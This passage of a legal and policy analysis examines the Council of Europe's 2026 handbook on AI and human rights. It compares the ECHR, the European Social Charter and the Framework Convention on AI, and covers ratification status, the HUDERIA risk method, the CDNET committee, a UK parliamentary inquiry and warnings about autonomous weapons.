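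The law is more precise about companies as employers. *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), on an employer that read an employee's messages, gives national courts six factors to examine:

- whether the employer gave clear notice in advance
- how extensive and intrusive the monitoring was
- whether there were legitimate reasons for it
- whether a less intrusive method was available
- what consequences it had for the employee
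- whether there were adequate safeguards

An official could apply these to productivity-tracking software almost unchanged. The ECSR adds that the right to work freely includes protection from unwarranted intrusions on privacy, and that new technology can create psychological risks that employers must address under health and safety rules. However, only 16 states have accepted its collective complaints procedure.

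### Where the Handbook overstates the law

The Handbook makes its strongest claim about companies in paragraph 65, which says that states "have an obligation" to protect people throughout the AI lifecycle through regulation, oversight and "mandatory human rights due diligence obligations". Due diligence here means that a company looks for possible harm to human rights, tries to prevent it and addresses any that occurs. The Handbook cites no case for the obligation in paragraph 65. The judgments it cites just before require reasonable and appropriate measures, which is much less specific.

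Paragraph 85 is more cautious. It cites a 2016 recommendation of the Committee of Ministers and calls on states to "encourage or, where appropriate, require" due diligence. That recommendation is not binding either, but its wording fits better with the wide margin the Handbook describes elsewhere. Officials should follow paragraph 85 and treat compulsory due diligence as one way to meet their obligations. It is surprising that paragraph 65 stayed in the text, given how closely the United Kingdom had examined milder wording in the business section.

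The Handbook's section on education has a similar problem. The Handbook says states should prohibit by law the profiling of children, except where it is in the child's best interests or there is an overriding public interest. It then says profiling "must also be excluded" for young people and adults in education, but gives no exception or citation. Read literally, this protects university students more strictly than children. It would also rule out some of the learning analytics that the same section lists among the uses of AI.

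Some of the Handbook's examples may not involve AI. The Handbook discusses an English court judgment against the British system for calculating universal credit, a welfare payment, and describes that system as AI. Yet the Handbook's own definition distinguishes AI from simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people, and a fixed method of calculating payments is probably software of that simpler kind. The judgment is still useful on automated decisions, but it offers little help with systems that learn from data.

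### What is missing

Paragraph 126, on remedies against police AI, is a single sentence noting that the technology "raises concerns" about the right to an effective remedy. Earlier paragraphs cover supervision of surveillance, and the general part explains that remedies must work in practice. Neither explains what an official should offer someone the police arrested because of a false match. The section on immigration is better because it explains that people facing removal need enough information to use the available procedures and support their complaints.

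The Handbook promises "good practices from Council of Europe member States" in its introduction, and the Council of Europe repeats the promise in the web edition, but none of the eight sectors has a section on them. The nearest equivalents are passing references, such as one to software that removes names from judgments, and links to Spanish and British guidance in the reading list on justice. The gap is hard to excuse because the group had asked governments for real examples in its questionnaire. The most detailed national examples are failures, including SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

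The Handbook does not discuss general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, as a separate subject, although Türkiye had asked for a reference to the EU's rules on them. It mentions generative AI only in particular uses, such as deepfakes in election campaigns and summaries for asylum caseworkers. This leaves officials without advice on the common situation in which a ministry builds a service on a model that an outside company trained, and neither the ministry nor its supplier can fully explain the results.

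The Handbook also does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. It comes closest in its definitions, which note that some systems may develop abilities their programmers did not foresee. The omission is easier to defend because the Handbook concentrates on everyday government. But *Öneryıldız*, which concerns the state's duty to protect life from dangerous activities, provided a legal starting point, and the Handbook uses it only to support procedures for finding errors.

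## The Handbook and the Framework Convention in 2026

When the Council of Europe published the Handbook in April 2026, 18 states and the EU had signed the Framework Convention, but none of them had ratified it. The EU has since ratified it, but the treaty is still not in force. The Handbook claims that the ECHR and the ESC apply where the Framework Convention does not, so for now this claim matters to every use of AI in every member state.

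### What the treaty requires

The treaty creates no new human rights. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes it as a common framework for applying states' existing legal obligations. The treaty's new duties concern how governments manage AI systems, from design to retirement. Article 1 lets states use laws, administrative measures or other means, and adjust them to the severity and likelihood of the harm.

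The treaty sets seven principles for AI activities. Those responsible must respect people's dignity and autonomy, treat them equally, and protect their privacy and personal data. Systems must be reliable, and how they work must be open to scrutiny. Someone must be accountable for any harm, and innovation must be safe. The Handbook explains some of these principles in practical terms. Accountability, for instance, may mean civil or criminal liability for whoever is responsible for a system. In the public sector, it may mean a procedure for contesting decisions.

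States must make remedies available for AI-related violations of human rights, but only "to the extent" that their other international obligations require remedies. This clause adds little by itself for a European state, because the ECHR already contains a right to an effective remedy. The accompanying information requirements are more useful, because authorities must document relevant facts about a system and, where appropriate, give them to the people it affects so that they can understand and use their rights. States should also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. If a system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting someone's rights, there should be safeguards such as human review.

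Of the Framework Convention's requirements, the duty to assess risk goes furthest beyond the older treaties. States must identify, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law before a system causes harm, and must do so again as needed. They must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, but the treaty itself bans none. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, criticised the draft in March 2024 for lacking clear prohibitions, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that followed the negotiations.

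Representatives of the states that join will meet as a Conference of the Parties to monitor the treaty, partly through reports from governments. Each party must also have an independent national body to oversee compliance. The treaty gives individuals no international court or committee to complain to.

### Who and what it covers

The treaty covers public authorities and private companies acting for them. For other private activity, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Either way, it must address the risks. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private actors to the negotiations, which included many governments from outside Europe. CAIDP reproduces the official explanation that differences between legal systems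 made it necessary to give states a choice between the two options.

Three areas fall partly or wholly outside:

- National defence is exempt without conditions. The Council of Europe's founding statute already excludes it from the organisation's work.
- States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.
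- Research and development are exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Civil society groups opposed the national security exemption. In September 2023 they asked the negotiators either to leave national security out of the text or to treat it only as a possible reason for restricting rights, provided the restriction was clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The ECHR already works essentially as the second option describes. The negotiators chose an exemption that refers states back to human rights law instead of writing these conditions into the treaty.

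### One ratification by December 2026

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty record (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June. Only the EU had ratified the convention, and there is no sign of another ratification since.

The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records a vote of 455 to 101 in favour of the EU's ratification, with 74 abstentions. The EU then deposited its ratification on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

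The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. A waiting period of about three months follows, so even four more ratifications in December 2026 would not bring the treaty into force before April 2027.

None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, since the EU joined on their behalf. The three member states will therefore probably have to come from the other 19, of which 15 have signed. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not, although Azerbaijan and Türkiye took part in drafting the Handbook. Moldova, Canada and Israel reported in April that they were working to speed up ratification, but only Moldova would count towards the three.

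### How the treaties compare

The Handbook presents the three treaties as complementary. They differ most in how they treat private companies and in what someone can do after suffering harm.

| | ECHR | ESC | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | All 46 member states | 42 member states, each for the provisions it has accepted | States inside or outside Europe that ratify, and the EU; nobody until it enters into force |
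| Private companies | Only through the state's duty to protect people | Only through the state's duty to protect people | Directly or through other measures, as each party chooses |
| National security | Covered, but states may justify restrictions on some rights | Covered, but states may justify restrictions | States may leave it out, on the stated understanding |
| Who can complain | Individuals, groups, companies and NGOs | Unions, employers' organisations and certain NGOs, in 16 states | No international complaints procedure |
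| To whom | The Court, after national remedies | The ECSR | National authorities |

Suppose a welfare office uses software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. This is the simplest case under the Framework Convention because the office is a public authority. The Convention would also cover a contractor running the software for the office. Before using the system, the office would have to look for risks such as discrimination by proxy, where neutral-looking data stands in for a protected characteristic. The Handbook gives the example of postcodes, which can reflect ethnicity or income. The office would also have to keep records that could help a claimant contest the result.

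The ECHR already applies to a benefits office's use of personal data and to any discrimination that results. The Dutch court ruling on SyRI, a welfare-fraud system, shows that the ECHR can be enough to defeat such a system. But a claimant generally has to discover the problem and go through the national courts before reaching Strasbourg. According to the Handbook, the ECHR may require an assessment of risks in advance. The Framework Convention makes this duty explicit, so it would help more than the older treaties before anyone loses a benefit.

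A security service might use a face-matching system to scan station cameras for people it considers a threat. The state could decide that this protects its national security interests and leave the system outside the Framework Convention. The service would then have no duty under the treaty to assess the system's risks or document how it works. If the police used the same software to look for shoplifters, the treaty would apply. A government could therefore change its treaty obligations by giving the task to a different agency, provided that national security was genuinely at stake.

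A state could not change its obligations under the ECHR by leaving national security out of the Framework Convention. National security is a legitimate aim for restricting privacy, but a security service still needs a clear legal basis, safeguards and a proportionate reason for each use of AI. The Handbook adds that a remedy before a judge may be essential when surveillance is secret. Its claim about the older treaties is strongest here, because the ECHR supplies the main legal limits that the Framework Convention allows a state to leave out, though the ESC would add little.

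If a company uses software to reject job applications and an applicant suspects that it disadvantages women, the Framework Convention's requirements would depend on the country. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures instead. The EU will apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act, which classes most recruitment software as high-risk. The United Kingdom has signed the treaty, but Overheid.nl lists no UK declaration on private actors.

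The applicant cannot sue the company at the European Court of Human Rights. She would have to bring a case against the state and argue that its laws or courts failed to protect her. The ECHR gives her no right to the job, and its main ban on discrimination applies only in connection with another ECHR right. Protocol No. 12 contains a broader ban, but only 20 member states have ratified it. The ESC fits better because it deals with employment directly. If the state accepts collective complaints, a union could use the ESC to challenge the country's rules, although this would not decide her own case.

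Under the Framework Convention, too, she might not learn that software had rejected her. Its provision on notice covers people *interacting* with an AI system, and someone who emails a CV may never interact with the software that scores it. She would have a better chance of finding out under the duty to give affected people relevant information, but that duty applies only "where appropriate".

The Handbook's claim about the ECHR is correct for all three cases. Its claim about the ESC is less accurate, because Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Switzerland are not parties to it. Of these four, all but Monaco have signed the Framework Convention. The Handbook states that member states "must align" their AI rules with their obligations under both older treaties, but Switzerland, for example, has no obligations under the ESC.

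The older treaties can also cover two uses of AI but protect people to different degrees. The security service faces detailed limits under the ECHR, while the employer faces only the rules its government has chosen, with wide discretion. The older treaties are not a full substitute for the Framework Convention, particularly for private companies and for checks before a system goes into use.

### HUDERIA and where the Handbook fits

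HUDERIA offers one way to carry out those checks. CAI, the committee that negotiated the treaty, adopted the method in November 2024. It has four main steps, which the welfare office could follow like this:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The office examines what the software is for, how it works and where it will be used. It considers early whether the system is suitable at all and how much further assessment it needs.
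2. **Stakeholder engagement.** It identifies the people the system could affect, such as claimants with disabilities or migrant families, and asks for their views.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** It examines possible harms in detail, including how serious they would be, how many people they would affect, whether anyone could reverse them and how likely they are.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to prevent or reduce the harms and what remedies to offer if they occur anyway.

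The office should revisit the assessment as the system or its context changes. For example, a system that was accurate during a trial may become less accurate when the benefit rules change.

The Handbook describes HUDERIA's legal status inconsistently. Paragraph 29 says that HUDERIA gives guidance on how to "operationalise and implement" the treaty's duties on risk assessment, but the attached footnote says that HUDERIA is "not a means to implement the Framework Convention". The footnote probably means that completing HUDERIA does not prove that a state has met its obligations. It also stresses that HUDERIA is voluntary, that it is not an aid to interpreting the treaty, and that states may adapt it or use another method. An official who reads only the main text could easily give HUDERIA too much weight.

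The same paragraph describes the Handbook as useful "supplementary information" for people applying HUDERIA. The two fit together well, because welfare office staff who use HUDERIA to look for harm to human rights also need to know what those rights involve. The Handbook's account of indirect discrimination could help them recognise in the third step that a neutral-looking rule on postcodes may be unlawful. Its account of effective remedies could help them judge in the fourth step whether an appeal form that nobody answers is good enough. Paragraph 29 would have been more useful with an example of this kind.

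### CDNET takes over the treaty

CDNET, the committee that succeeded CAI in January 2026, held its first meeting on 15–17 April. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), Gianluca Esposito, the Director General of Human Rights and Rule of Law, called CDNET the "custodian" of the Framework Convention and encouraged work towards its early entry into force. The term "custodian" comes from his speech, not a committee decision, and CDNET's role is distinct from that of the future Conference of the Parties.

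CDNET elected Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain as chair and Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the treaty negotiations, as vice-chair. Sofia Kastranta, the Handbook's rapporteur, joined the bureau. The committee granted observer status to 34 organisations, including CAIDP and ENNHRI, the human rights institutions' network that had commented on the Handbook. Türkiye objected to another applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate. The members unanimously accepted the objection, but the Netherlands had the matter reopened the next day, and the committee postponed a decision.

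Much of the meeting dealt with practical additions to HUDERIA. The committee asked for a revised draft on stakeholder engagement and a first draft on who is responsible for what during an AI project. It set up online working groups on public procurement and on how HUDERIA can work alongside other standards, and left templates for later.

The work on procurement and responsibilities could fill one of the Handbook's larger gaps. A ministry that builds a service on an outside company's model needs to know what information to demand in the contract and who must act when something goes wrong. Members called clear procurement guidelines crucial for reducing risks.

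CDNET has not decided whether to deal only with AI or also with other new technologies. Members discussed the question and showed interest in AI companions, neurotechnology and quantum computing. They set up another working group, which first met on 12 May, to map trends in AI that raise human rights concerns. The committee planned its second meeting for 21–23 October.

The draft report does not mention the Handbook, which the Council published the same month. CDNET appointed representatives to six other committees, on subjects such as education, crime and children's rights, but none to the CDDH. Kastranta's place on the bureau provides a personal link, but a formal one would be sensible because CDNET is now writing practical instructions for assessing effects on human rights, and the CDDH has just finished explaining the case law those instructions depend on.

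### A British inquiry and a warning about war

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, examines many of the problems the Handbook addresses. The committee, whose members come from both houses, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses. The report's summary and introduction do not mention the Handbook, but its findings are a useful test of the Handbook's approach.

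The committee accepted that many existing laws may apply to AI but found the British legal landscape "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators and some people left without redress. It especially criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability to organisations that use their systems and are often less able to spot risks. The examples it heard included facial recognition in public places and software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason.

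During the drafting of the Handbook, the United Kingdom had argued for softer wording on how the older treaties apply because national implementation differs. The committee's findings suggest instead that if national law leaves gaps, officials need a clearer statement of what the treaties require, and probably new legislation as well. The committee called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to respond.

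In November, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, addressed the use of AI in conflict, a subject outside the Framework Convention. His *AI in conflict* (2026) opens with an imagined world in which algorithms turn the selection of military targets into an automated "factory of targets". Ancsy (2026), in *Európa Tanács*, reported his warning that autonomous weapons able to choose and attack targets without human intervention are already in use. O'Flaherty accepted that AI used responsibly could help to protect civilians, but argued that these systems can be opaque and unpredictable, and that mistakes had already had devastating results. He also warned that military technology could move into civilian life, where people could use it to manipulate information or disrupt infrastructure.

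O'Flaherty pointed to a UN meeting in Geneva on 16–20 November, where governments were to discuss opening negotiations on a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons. According to Ancsy, O'Flaherty wanted governments to legally require meaningful human control over the use of force.

The Framework Convention places no such requirement on armed forces, because it excludes national defence. The ECHR does not, and its right to life still matters in wartime. However, a state can derogate from that right for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war, so whether a particular death violates it may depend on the law of armed conflict. The Handbook has no section on military uses of AI. A defence ministry official would learn from it that human rights law may apply, but would need other guidance to decide whether a targeting system is lawful.
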